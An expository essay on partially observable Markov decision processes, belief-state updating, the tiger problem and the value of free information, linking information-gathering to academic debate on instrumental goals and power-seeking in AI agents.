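# Partial observability, belief states and information-gathering as instrumental power

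## Acting when part of the world is hidden

An agent faces partial observability when it has to act without seeing everything that affects the results of its actions. A doctor, for example, treats a disease she can only infer from symptoms and tests, and a robot in an office building has to choose a direction at a corridor junction that looks like a dozen others. Some of the actions such agents take are useful only for the information they provide. A blood test doesn't treat the disease, but the doctor orders it because the result may change what she prescribes.

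The standard model of this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explained it to AI researchers, with problems such as robot navigation, factory control and oil exploration in mind. The POMDP builds on a simpler model in which the agent sees everything.

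### When the agent sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that chooses one action after another in a world whose current state it always knows. It has these parts:

- a set of states $S$, each a complete description of the world as far as the problem goes;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
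- a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number for how good it is, right away, to take action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve any prediction. The agent always knows its current state, though it may be very unsure what its action will do. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and as 8.1 if it is two. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies to an agent that does not discount but whose run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

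A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy attains from $s$, and it satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted average of the optimal values of the states the action may lead to. An agent that picks the action with the largest such sum in every state follows an optimal policy.

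Decision theorists use a more general description of what an agent wants than step-by-step rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets it out for decision trees. Each final outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$. A strategy, together with any chance events in the world, yields a probability distribution over outcomes, or "lottery", whose expected utility is the average $\sum_o p(o)\,u(o)$. An expected-utility maximiser adopts a strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility available. The MDP agent is a special case if we treat the whole course of events as the outcome and the discounted sum of rewards as its utility. Tarsney regards that sum as a fairly specific assumption about what an agent wants. He also calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption, but about how the agent pursues its ends, since it is compatible with any ranking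 of outcomes.

### When signals replace the state

A POMDP keeps all the parts of an MDP and adds a set of possible observations, with a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. Transitions and rewards still depend on the true state, but the agent cannot see that state and receives only the observations.

An agent that cannot see the full state cannot apply a policy that maps states to actions. A policy that maps only the latest signal to an action can fail completely. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) gives a small example. An agent moves left or right along a row of four cells with a wall at each end. The third cell is the goal. When the agent reaches it, it collects a reward of 1, and its next move in either direction places it at random in one of the other three cells.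 The agent can see only whether it is at the goal. It should go right from the first and second cells and left from the fourth, but the three look identical. If it always goes right, it will sooner or later land in the fourth cell and push against the wall forever. If it always goes left, it will get stuck in the first cell in the same way. Choosing at random frees it but wastes moves.

An agent with memory does better. Its best plan is to go right twice, then left, stopping as soon as the goal appears. If it started in the second cell, it reaches the goal on the first move, and if it started in the first cell, on the second. If two moves have failed, it must be in the fourth cell, one step from the goal. The plan takes two moves on average, while an agent that could see its cell would need one and a third, so the hidden state adds two thirds of a move per round.

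The agent's best action therefore depends on what it has done and observed so far. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) distinguishes the two models this way: the optimal action depends on the state alone in an MDP and on the history in a POMDP. The number of possible histories grows quickly, and with three actions and two signals there are about 60 million after ten steps. The agent can instead plan from a belief state, which summarises its history without loss by assigning a probability to each possible state of the world.

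### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP also comes from the 1994 paper, where Cassandra and colleagues describe it as a modified version of a classic problem. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward behind the other, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. The agent may open either door, or it may stand still and listen. Kaelbling and colleagues attached the numbers that have since become usual:

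| Action | If the tiger is on the left | If the tiger is on the right | Signal | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Uninformative | Tiger moves to a random door |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Uninformative | Tiger moves to a random door |
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 | None |

The game goes on after a door opens, with the tiger behind a freshly chosen door and the agent back at even odds.

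An agent that could see through the doors would collect 10 on every move. An agent that has heard nothing and opens a door at random can expect $(10-100)/2=-45$. If it has a single move, it should listen, but only because listening gives a reward of $-1$ instead of an expected $-45$, since the growl comes too late to guide its choice of door.

Two moves are no better than one. After one growl the agent is 85 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would have an expected value of $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$, so the agent does better to listen again, for a total of −2. With three moves, it can listen twice before deciding. The two growls agree with probability 0.745, which leaves the agent about 97 per cent sure where the tiger is and makes opening the other door worth about 6.7. If the growls disagree, the agent is back where it began and spends its last move listening.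 Without discounting, the whole plan has an expected value of about +2.7. The agent gains because it has time to learn something and act on it, even though its hearing is no better.

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for the version that runs indefinitely with discounting. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, opens the opposite door, and starts again. When they lowered the accuracy of hearing from 85 to 65 per cent, the required lead rose from two growls to five.

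*Convex Is Back* (2025), which proposes a deep-learning method for solving POMDPs, still works through the tiger problem with the same payoffs for the doors. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, use it as a teaching example, though they acknowledge that it lacks meaningful dynamics. The problem is mainly useful because it separates two effects of actions. Listening changes what the agent knows without moving the tiger, while opening a door changes the world and is followed by a random signal, with either result equally likely.

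Few real actions only gather information or only change the state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot that stops to ask the way also loses time, and a robot that drives on and crashes learns that the corridor was a dead end. A POMDP therefore has no separate category for information-gathering. Every action affects the state and has a probability of producing each signal, and a good plan weighs both together with the reward. Lauri and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows down at a junction without traffic lights to read the intentions of pedestrians and other drivers, and gets through sooner as a result. They also describe a robot arm whose first few pushes at an odd-shaped object reveal its centre of mass, which makes the later pushes more effective.

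Sometimes it is better to act carefully without gathering more information. Shani (2024), in *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning*, describes a robot crossing ground that may be unstable. It can scan the ground and then move fast over the stable parts, or skip the scan and move slowly. The better option depends on how likely the ground is to be unstable, how long the scan takes and how large the penalty is for crossing an unstable patch.

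### Unknown states and unknown rules

The agent in the tiger problem is uncertain only about where the tiger is. It knows how accurate its hearing is, the penalty for a mistake, and that the tiger moves after each opening. Most agents know much less. If this agent did not know whether its hearing was right 85 or 65 per cent of the time, it would be unsure how the world works as well as what state the world is in. It could not tell whether hearing two more growls from one door than from the other was enough evidence to act on.

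A standard way to turn ignorance of the second kind into ignorance of the first is to make the unknown rule part of the hidden state. The two hidden states of the tiger problem then become four: tiger left with good hearing, tiger left with poor hearing, and the same pair for the right. The agent's hearing never changes, but the agent can learn about it. If the tiger stays put, a long string of contradictory growls is evidence of poor hearing.

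*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) applies this construction to an agent that sees its current state perfectly but does not know the transition probabilities. The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and an agent that solves it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given its own beliefs and goals. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to agents that know neither the current state nor how the environment works.

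Partial observability is more common than it looks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) argues that it arises whenever a learning system trains under a limited range of conditions and then encounters new ones. Even if the system can see the whole state of its new environment, its training leaves it uncertain how that environment behaves, so it should plan as though part of the state were hidden.

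Planning exactly with this construction would require searching a space that Guez and colleagues describe as enormous. The agent also needs a prior, a starting probability for each set of rules that might hold, and it cannot come to believe in rules to which the prior gave zero probability. On average, it cannot do better than an agent that knew the rules from the outset, and it does equally well only in special cases, such as when its prior was already certain of the true rules.

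### Instrumental goals and power

In the tiger problem, listening always has a reward of −1, and the agent listens only because what it hears helps it choose a door. Philosophers call a goal instrumental if an agent pursues it because it helps to achieve other goals, and final if the agent values it for its own sake. Some things, such as money, help with many different final goals. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom used this observation to predict that intelligent AI agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental ones.

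Power is the most discussed candidate. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A person in physical restraints has little power, since she can't do most of what she might want to do. The paper measures power by averaging optimal value over many possible reward functions. However, its theorems concern MDPs, where the agent always sees the state and so has nothing to find out about it.

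Tarsney lists information among plausible instrumental goals, along with resources and cognitive enhancement, and says that all of these are "clearly ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals". The tiger problem seems to support this claim, though slightly oddly, because listening gives the agent no new options. It could already open either door. But if it hears two growls and they agree, its chance of opening the door it wants rises from 50 to 97 per cent. A zookeeper looking for the tiger would gain just as much from the same two growls. An agent that cared only about saving effort, and would have left both doors closed anyway, would gain nothing from listening and would waste effort doing it.

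An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. He says that money would further many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent may not seek out all the information that would help it. We should therefore ask whether knowing more is a kind of power for agents that cannot see their whole world, and if so, for which of them.

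## Belief states: turning a hidden world into a fully observed problem

In the tiger problem, an agent that hears two growls from the same side is 97 per cent sure the tiger is behind that door and assigns the remaining 3 per cent to the other door. These probabilities make up its belief state $b$, which gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. The agent always knows its own belief, even when it does not know the state of the world, so it can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed problem and plan with the methods for ordinary MDPs.

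### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. It works out its new belief in three steps:

1. It predicts. For each state $s'$, it adds up the probability of arriving there from every state it might have been in, which gives $\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$.
2. It weights each prediction by the likelihood of the signal, $O(s',a,o)$, which is the probability of observing $o$ if action $a$ has led to $s'$.
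3. It renormalises. The products no longer sum to 1, so the agent divides each of them by their total. That total is $\Pr(o\mid b,a)$, the probability of the signal as judged before it arrived.

Together the steps give

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)},$$

which is Bayes' rule with a prediction put in front of it.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. If it hears a growl from the left, the products are $0.85\times0.5=0.425$ for the left and $0.15\times0.5=0.075$ for the right. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. After a second growl from the left, the products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and dividing by their total, 0.745, raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to about 0.970. If the second growl comes from the right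 instead, the two products are equal and the agent is back at 0.5 for each side.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same factor. The order of the growls doesn't matter, only how many more have come from one side than the other. If the agent's hearing is right 65 per cent of the time, the factor is about 1.9. The best policy then requires a lead of five growls, which makes the agent about 96 per cent sure. An agent with poor hearing therefore opens a door at nearly the same confidence as one with good hearing, but takes longer to become that confident.

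When the agent opens a door, the prediction step alone resets the belief to 0.5, however sure the agent was before.

Kaelbling and colleagues show the two steps working together in the row of four cells with the goal in the third, except that a move now goes the wrong way one time in ten. The agent begins with a probability of one third on each cell other than the goal. After it moves right, the predicted probabilities are 0.067 for the first cell, 0.300 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for the fourth. The agent does not see the goal, which it would have recognised, so the goal's probability drops to zero and the others rise to 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After another move right without success, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Because its moves are unreliable, the agent can never quite rule out the first two cells.

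### Why the belief can replace the history

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient if the full data would add nothing for the purpose at hand. A belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, so once the agent has computed it correctly, remembering individual actions and signals would not help it earn more reward.

To see why, take any plan $p$ for the remaining moves, including plans that react to signals still to come. If the true state is $s$, the plan has some expected total reward $V_p(s)$. How the agent got to $s$ makes no difference to this number, because in a Markov process the state and the plan between them fix the probabilities of everything that follows. The agent does not know $s$, so the plan is worth

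$$V_p(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,V_p(s)$$

to it. The history affects this sum only through $b$. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same value after both, and a plan that is best after one is best after the other, given the same number of moves left.

An agent that has heard one growl from the left holds the same belief as one that has heard left, right and left again: both give a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The roughly 60 million possible histories of ten moves lead to only 21 different beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other since a door last opened, and that lead can run from ten on the left to ten on the right. Most problems do not reduce to such a small set of beliefs.

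Kaelbling and colleagues took the result from operations research. They cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) and Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), which uses machine maintenance as its example. By 1982, when Monahan published *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, researchers had also applied such models to quality control and internal auditing.

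A cruder summary than the belief can lose something the agent needs. Kaelbling and colleagues reject recording only the most probable state because the agent must also account for its uncertainty. In the tiger problem, the most probable state is the same after one growl from the left as after two, but an agent with one move remaining should listen again after one growl and open the right-hand door after two.

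The belief can also contain more than the agent needs. In the tiger problem with no time limit, an agent that starts at even odds can follow the best policy without computing any probabilities. It only needs to count, up to two, how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues extract a small controller of this kind automatically from their solution. More generally, as Laouar and colleagues point out, two signals may produce very different beliefs under which the same policy is best.

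The update formula and the argument for sufficiency do not depend on the agent's goal. If a treasure hunter and a zookeeper start with the same belief, take the same actions, hear the same things and get no extra evidence from their rewards, they will agree about where the tiger is and differ only in which door they want to open.

### Planning over beliefs

The belief process is an MDP whose states are belief states. Its actions are those of the original problem. When the agent takes action $a$ at belief $b$, each possible signal $o$ leads to one new belief, $b^{a,o}$, with probability $\Pr(o\mid b,a)$. The reward is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the belief:

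$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

The optimal value then satisfies the same kind of equation as in an ordinary MDP:

$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big[\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^*\big(b^{a,o}\big)\Big].$$

The reward for a belief state is the average of the rewards for the possible states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. If the agent updates its beliefs with a correct model, those probabilities match its actual chances of being in each state, so the average equals its true expected reward. The agent therefore can't gain by merely believing that it is in a good state, though Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the reward function seems to allow this.

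We can derive the +2.7 of the three-move tiger problem by working backwards from the last move with this equation, known as the Bellman equation. Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. On the last move, opening the right-hand door is worth $10b-100(1-b)=110b-100$ and listening is worth −1, so opening that door is better than listening when $b$ exceeds 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door is best when $b$ is below 0.1. With one move left, a belief of 0.5 or 0.85 is therefore worth −1, and a belief of 0.970 is worth about 6.7.

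Now suppose the agent is at 0.85 with two moves left. If it listens, it pays 1, and its belief goes to 0.970 with probability 0.745 or back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The value of listening is therefore

$$-1+0.745\times6.7+0.255\times(-1)\approx3.7.$$

Opening the right-hand door now would be worth −6.5, plus −1 for the next move. With three moves left and even odds, the first growl raises the agent's probability for one door or the other to 0.85. The two remaining moves are then worth 3.7, so listening is worth $-1+3.7=2.7$, while opening a door at random would be worth −47.

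In this calculation, listening is an ordinary action with a negative reward and a set of possible next states. The agent chooses it for the same reason that an agent in a fully observed maze walks down an unrewarding corridor, which is to get somewhere better. An optimal agent therefore investigates without needing a separate reward for learning, often called a curiosity bonus. At a belief of 0.85, the agent's average belief after one more growl is $0.745\times0.970+0.255\times0.5$, which is 0.85 again. The agent listens because its belief will move, and in one of the two cases it will move far enough to make opening a door worthwhile.

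Designers of planning algorithms do sometimes add such bonuses, usually for reducing entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Laouar and colleagues object that entropy alone does not measure how much a piece of information is worth to a planner. Suppose the growl also revealed whether the tiger was male or female. It would remove more uncertainty, but the agent would still open the same door. An entropy bonus would reward the agent for this extra information, even though the Bellman equation gives it no value.

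### What the reduction costs

The tiger problem has two states, but its belief process has infinitely many, one for every probability between 0 and 1. With three states the beliefs fill a triangle, and with $n$ states they fill an $(n-1)$-dimensional simplex. An agent that observes the state can store its policy as a short table with an action for each state, but an agent that acts on beliefs needs a rule that gives an action for every point in the simplex.

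From a given starting belief, however, an agent with finitely many actions and signals can reach at most $(|A|\cdot|\text{signals}|)^d$ beliefs after $d$ steps, because each history leads to one belief. In the extreme case of perfect hearing, an agent in the tiger problem would only ever be at even odds or certain where the tiger is. This causes trouble for agents that learn by practice. *Convex Is Back* notes that a network trained with perfect hearing never encounters the beliefs at which it should switch from listening to opening a door, so its training doesn't determine where that switch should happen.

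A planner with a fixed number of steps can also compute the optimal value exactly across the whole continuum of beliefs. Smallwood and Sondik showed that this value is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the belief. There are finitely many plans, and by the argument for sufficiency, the value of each is an average weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The optimal value at each belief is the value of the best plan there.

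Planning further ahead is hard because the number of plans grows so quickly. A plan for $t$ moves needs an action for every sequence of signals that might arrive, so the tiger problem has 3 plans for one move, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most are never best at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-move plans are ever best, and they designed an algorithm that avoids listing all the useless ones. Even so, in 1998 it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 signals. Later programs handle much larger problems, mostly by computing approximate answers.

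Better programming probably won't remove the difficulty altogether. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into this one, so a fast general method for finding these policies would also solve everything in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Fully observed MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, and the belief process is fully observed too. But those methods take longer as the number of states grows, and the belief process has far too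 many states for them to be fast.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* explains that the 1987 result covers problems that run for a finite number of steps, with no limit on the size of a policy's description. If the policy has to be small, the problem drops to the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which lies inside PSPACE and is probably easier, though still very hard. All of these results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out quick solutions for problems with a helpful structure, such as the tiger problem.

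Some planning questions become undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every problem, even with unlimited time and memory. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for the question of whether a planning problem has a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. It is also undecidable whether some policy for a POMDP that runs forever has an expected total reward above a given threshold, with or without discounting.

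Although comparing the optimal value exactly with a threshold is undecidable, a planner can still approximate the optimal value of a discounted problem as closely as it likes by looking far enough ahead. If $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward is larger than 100 in size, the discounted rewards after the hundredth step add up to less than 0.03, so the planner can ignore them and still know the optimal value to within that margin. It may fail to settle the comparison only when the optimal value is exactly at the threshold or extremely close to it. An undiscounted problem has no such cut-off, since late rewards count in full.

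### A correct model, exact updating and rewards for the world

The reduction assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem thinks its hearing is right 85 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65. After two agreeing growls, it is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is and expects to gain 6.7 by opening the other door. But the tiger is where the agent thinks only 78 per cent of the time, and opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The agent updates its beliefs correctly given its model, and further listening will not fix the error unless the model includes poor hearing as a possibility.

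Dixon (2026) reports what may be a real example in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*. His system manages an investment portfolio by estimating which of several hidden economic conditions holds, and it kept assigning a high probability to "crisis" while markets did fairly well. Dixon suspects that the list of conditions was wrong because "crisis" covered several kinds of uncertainty that needed separate states. He distinguishes this problem from bad updating and argues that better calibration cannot fix a wrong list. The distinction is sound, but either problem could explain his example. In his framework, a large language model turns documents and market data into probabilities. This only approximates Bayes' rule, and a model that overreacted to alarming news could produce the same pattern.

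The sufficiency of a belief state depends on exact updating. Suppose an agent with the right model mistakenly counts the same growl twice. Its belief is now 0.970, the same as that of an agent that has heard two separate growls, but it should be 0.85. With one move left, the first agent should listen and the second should open a door. The two agents hold the same belief but have different best actions, so the belief no longer summarises everything relevant in the history. Checking the log would help the first agent, but it would not have helped if the agent had updated correctly. Such errors are hard to avoid in large problems. A world with 30 independent yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and many planners track a sample of possible states instead of the full distribution.

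The last assumption is that rewards depend on the world and the agent's actions, not on the belief itself. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, studies systems that deliberately violate it. For example, a radar operator may want to know where a target is while using an expensive sensor as little as possible. Krishnamurthy models this with a cost for using each sensor plus a penalty for uncertainty, such as the entropy of the belief or its expected squared error. The belief is still a sufficient statistic and a Bellman equation still holds, but the value function generally no longer consists of finitely many linear pieces, even over a finite number of steps.

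Such penalties also change the agent's goal. Under an ordinary goal, the immediate reward of an action at even odds is the average of its rewards at the two certainties, so it can't be lower at even odds than at both certainties. An entropy penalty makes it lower, because the penalty is 1 bit at even odds, 0.61 after one growl, 0.20 after two that agree, and zero at certainty. Most reward functions that treat beliefs as ordinary states create goals of this kind, which no rewards on the world could reproduce. Suppose someone nails both doors shut and listening itself no longer reduces the reward. An agent with the entropy penalty will keep listening to the tiger as long as it has any doubt left, while an agent with an ordinary goal has no reason to listen because it can no longer act on what it hears.

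## Why free information never lowers expected value for a standard agent

In the tiger problem, each growl lowers the agent's reward by 1 and takes up a move, so the total reward includes both the benefit of the information and these losses. We can isolate the benefit by making the growls free. Free information is a signal that the agent receives without losing reward or a move, and that changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes. The value of information is the optimal expected value when the agent decides after the signal, minus the optimal expected value when it decides without it. For an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, the value of free information is never negative.

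A one-shot version of the tiger problem shows why. The agent acts once, either opening the left door, opening the right door, or leaving for a payoff of 0. As usual, the payoff is −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. The tiger doesn't move, and the agent initially considers it equally likely to be behind either door. Before choosing, the agent may hear some free growls, each of which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85.

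### Optimal value is convex in the belief

With $b$ again the probability that the tiger is on the left, the agent's optimal value is the highest of three numbers, for opening the right-hand door, leaving and opening the left-hand door:

$$V(b)=\max\big(110b-100,\;0,\;10-110b\big).$$

$V$ is 0 for beliefs between about 0.09 and 0.91. Outside that range, it rises linearly to 10 at beliefs of 0 and 1, where the agent is certain.

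A function is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Optimal value is a convex function of the belief because the value of each fixed plan is linear in the belief, as Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. To see why, take two beliefs and a third between them. The plan that is best at the middle belief has a value there equal to the weighted average of its values at the outer two. But the agent can switch to the best plan at each outer belief, so the weighted average of the optimal values there can't be lower than the optimal value in the middle.

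The argument also applies to plans with many moves. The optimal value remains convex even when the number of moves is unlimited, though it may then no longer consist of finitely many straight pieces.

The other ingredient is that the agent's belief after a signal averages to its belief before the signal. Write $b^o$ for the belief after signal $o$. By Bayes' rule, $\Pr(o)\,b^o(s)=\Pr(o\mid s)\,b(s)$, and the probabilities of the possible signals in any state add up to 1, so

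$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,b^o(s)=\sum_o \Pr(o\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s).$$

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied to $V$, it gives

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V(b^o)\;\ge\;V\Big(\sum_o \Pr(o)\,b^o\Big)=V(b).$$

The left-hand side is the optimal value of deciding after the signal, and the right-hand side is the optimal value of deciding without it.

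### A signal must be able to change the plan

Suppose plan $p$ is best before the signal. The value of $p$ is linear in the belief, so $V(b)$ equals the average of $V_p(b^o)$ over the signals, and the value of information is

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\big[V(b^o)-V_p(b^o)\big].$$

Each bracket is what the agent gains by dropping $p$ after hearing $o$. None is negative, so the sum is positive exactly when some possible signal would make another plan better than $p$. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives this as the condition for a strict gain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, claims a strict gain whenever the set of best acts differs between signals, which is slightly too strong. If the agent's hearing were right exactly 10 times in 11, opening the far door after one growl would be worth 0, the same as leaving. The best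 acts would then be "open right or leave" after a growl from the left and "open left or leave" after one from the right. These sets differ, but leaving is in both, so hearing the growl adds no expected value.

At the usual accuracy, one free growl is also worth nothing. It moves the agent's belief to 0.85 or 0.15, where opening the better door yields −6.5, so the agent leaves whatever it hears. Two free growls are another matter. If they disagree, the agent leaves. If they agree, it opens the opposite door, and it is right with probability 0.7225 and wrong with probability 0.0225. The pair is therefore worth

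$$0.7225\times10-0.0225\times100=4.975.$$

The same calculation for longer series, all heard before the agent chooses, gives:

| Number of free growls | Value of the series | Added by the last growl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.975 | 4.975 |
| 3 | 5.804 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 7.707 | 1.903 |
| 5 | 8.129 | 0.423 |

A series of growls can't be worth more than 10, the value of seeing through the doors, so the gain from each extra growl must eventually shrink. It doesn't shrink steadily, because a growl is worth a lot when it can move the agent's belief off the flat floor of the trough, and that takes a lead of two growls for one side. If the first two growls disagree, a third can only give one side a lead of one, but a fourth may then extend that lead to two.

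### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, without mentioning convexity. An agent chooses among acts $A_j$, is unsure which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true, and can first make a free observation with possible results $E_k$. Write $u_{ij}$ for the utility of act $A_j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let

$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

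This is the part of act $A_j$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the result is $E_k$. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so its expected utility is $\max_j\sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent that observes first can pick a different act for each result, so its expected utility is $\sum_k\max_j f(j,k)$. The sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums, which proves the theorem.

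For two free growls, the values of $f$ are:

| Act | Both from the left | One from each side | Both from the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | −36.0125 | −11.475 | 2.4875 | −45 |
| Open right door | 2.4875 | −11.475 | −36.0125 | −45 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each result | 2.4875 | 0 | 2.4875 | 4.975 |

Listening lets an agent take the best entry in each column instead of choosing one whole row, the best of which is worth 0.

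Pettigrew reaches the same result without algebra. Whatever the agent learns, it will then consider its new choice at least as good as the one it would have made without the evidence. If the agent will be glad to have the evidence however the evidence turns out, it should want it now.

True information can leave someone worse off. In Pettigrew's example, staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Someone who finds the three equally likely stays in, because going out is worth 7 on average. If she learns that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10 and she goes. If it is in fact windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got without the information. But the theorem concerns the average over everything she might learn. Before asking whether it is raining, she can expect $\tfrac23\times10+\tfrac13\times8\approx9.3$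 if she asks and 8 if she doesn't.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws out several assumptions that Good left implicit. Together with those that Pettigrew adds, the premises are:

1. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility depends on outcomes and not on its own beliefs.
2. The agent's choice of act does not change how probable the hidden states are. (In a POMDP, actions can move the world into a new state, but choosing an action is no evidence about the present one.)
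3. The observation is free, and making it alters neither the state nor what the acts will lead to. Striking a match to check that it is dry breaks this premise.
4. Exactly one of a known list of results will occur, and what the agent learns is true.
5. The agent will update by Bayes' rule.
6. It will then choose an act that is best by its new beliefs.
7. It is certain now that it will do both.

Noisy signals are compatible with the fourth premise. A growl may come from the wrong side, but the agent learns only that it heard a growl from the left, which is true. When a premise fails, for instance because other people respond to what the agent knows, refusing free evidence can be better.

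Skyrms also shows that the premise about Bayes' rule is stronger than the theorem needs. Jensen's inequality requires only that the agent's expected future belief equal its present one. The belief can change in any way that meets this condition, so the theorem also covers a half-heard noise the agent couldn't put into words, or an insight it reaches just by thinking.

### Earlier proofs by Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

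Good was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957. On one view of probability, a statement has one probability relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and both are correct. Ayer asked why, in that case, someone betting on a horse should use the probability based on more evidence. Good replied that the evidence we already have is like a written record, and consulting it is an almost free observation. Graves (1989) objects that this treats consulting existing evidence like gathering new evidence, when only gathering involves time. Someone who plans to gather new evidence has to rely now on how she will respond to it later, which is why the last premise matters.

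Frank Ramsey had proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in 1986. Ramsey drew optimal expected utility as a function of the probability of an unknown proposition and argued that the curve bends upwards everywhere. The value of an experiment is then the vertical gap between the curve and a straight line joining two points on it. He allowed for experiments that shift the probability without settling whether the proposition is true. Because his agent could adjust its act by tiny amounts, the curve had no straight stretch, and any relevant evidence was worth something. In the tiger problem, by contrast, one growl is worth nothing because the agent has only three acts.

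Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent 1929/30 in Cambridge, published a closely related argument in the journal *Mind* in 1931. She compared a gambler who knows only the general chance of an event with one who learns more about each case before betting. Torsell illustrates this with coins drawn from a bag. Suppose two in five coins are red, and red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and blue ones 30 per cent, so that a randomly drawn coin lands heads half the time. A gambler who bets 1 at even odds without seeing the coin's colour has an expected gain of zero. If he sees the colour first, he can bet on heads for red coins, with an expected gain of 0.6, and tails for blue ones, with an expected gain of 0.4, which averages 0.48 per toss.

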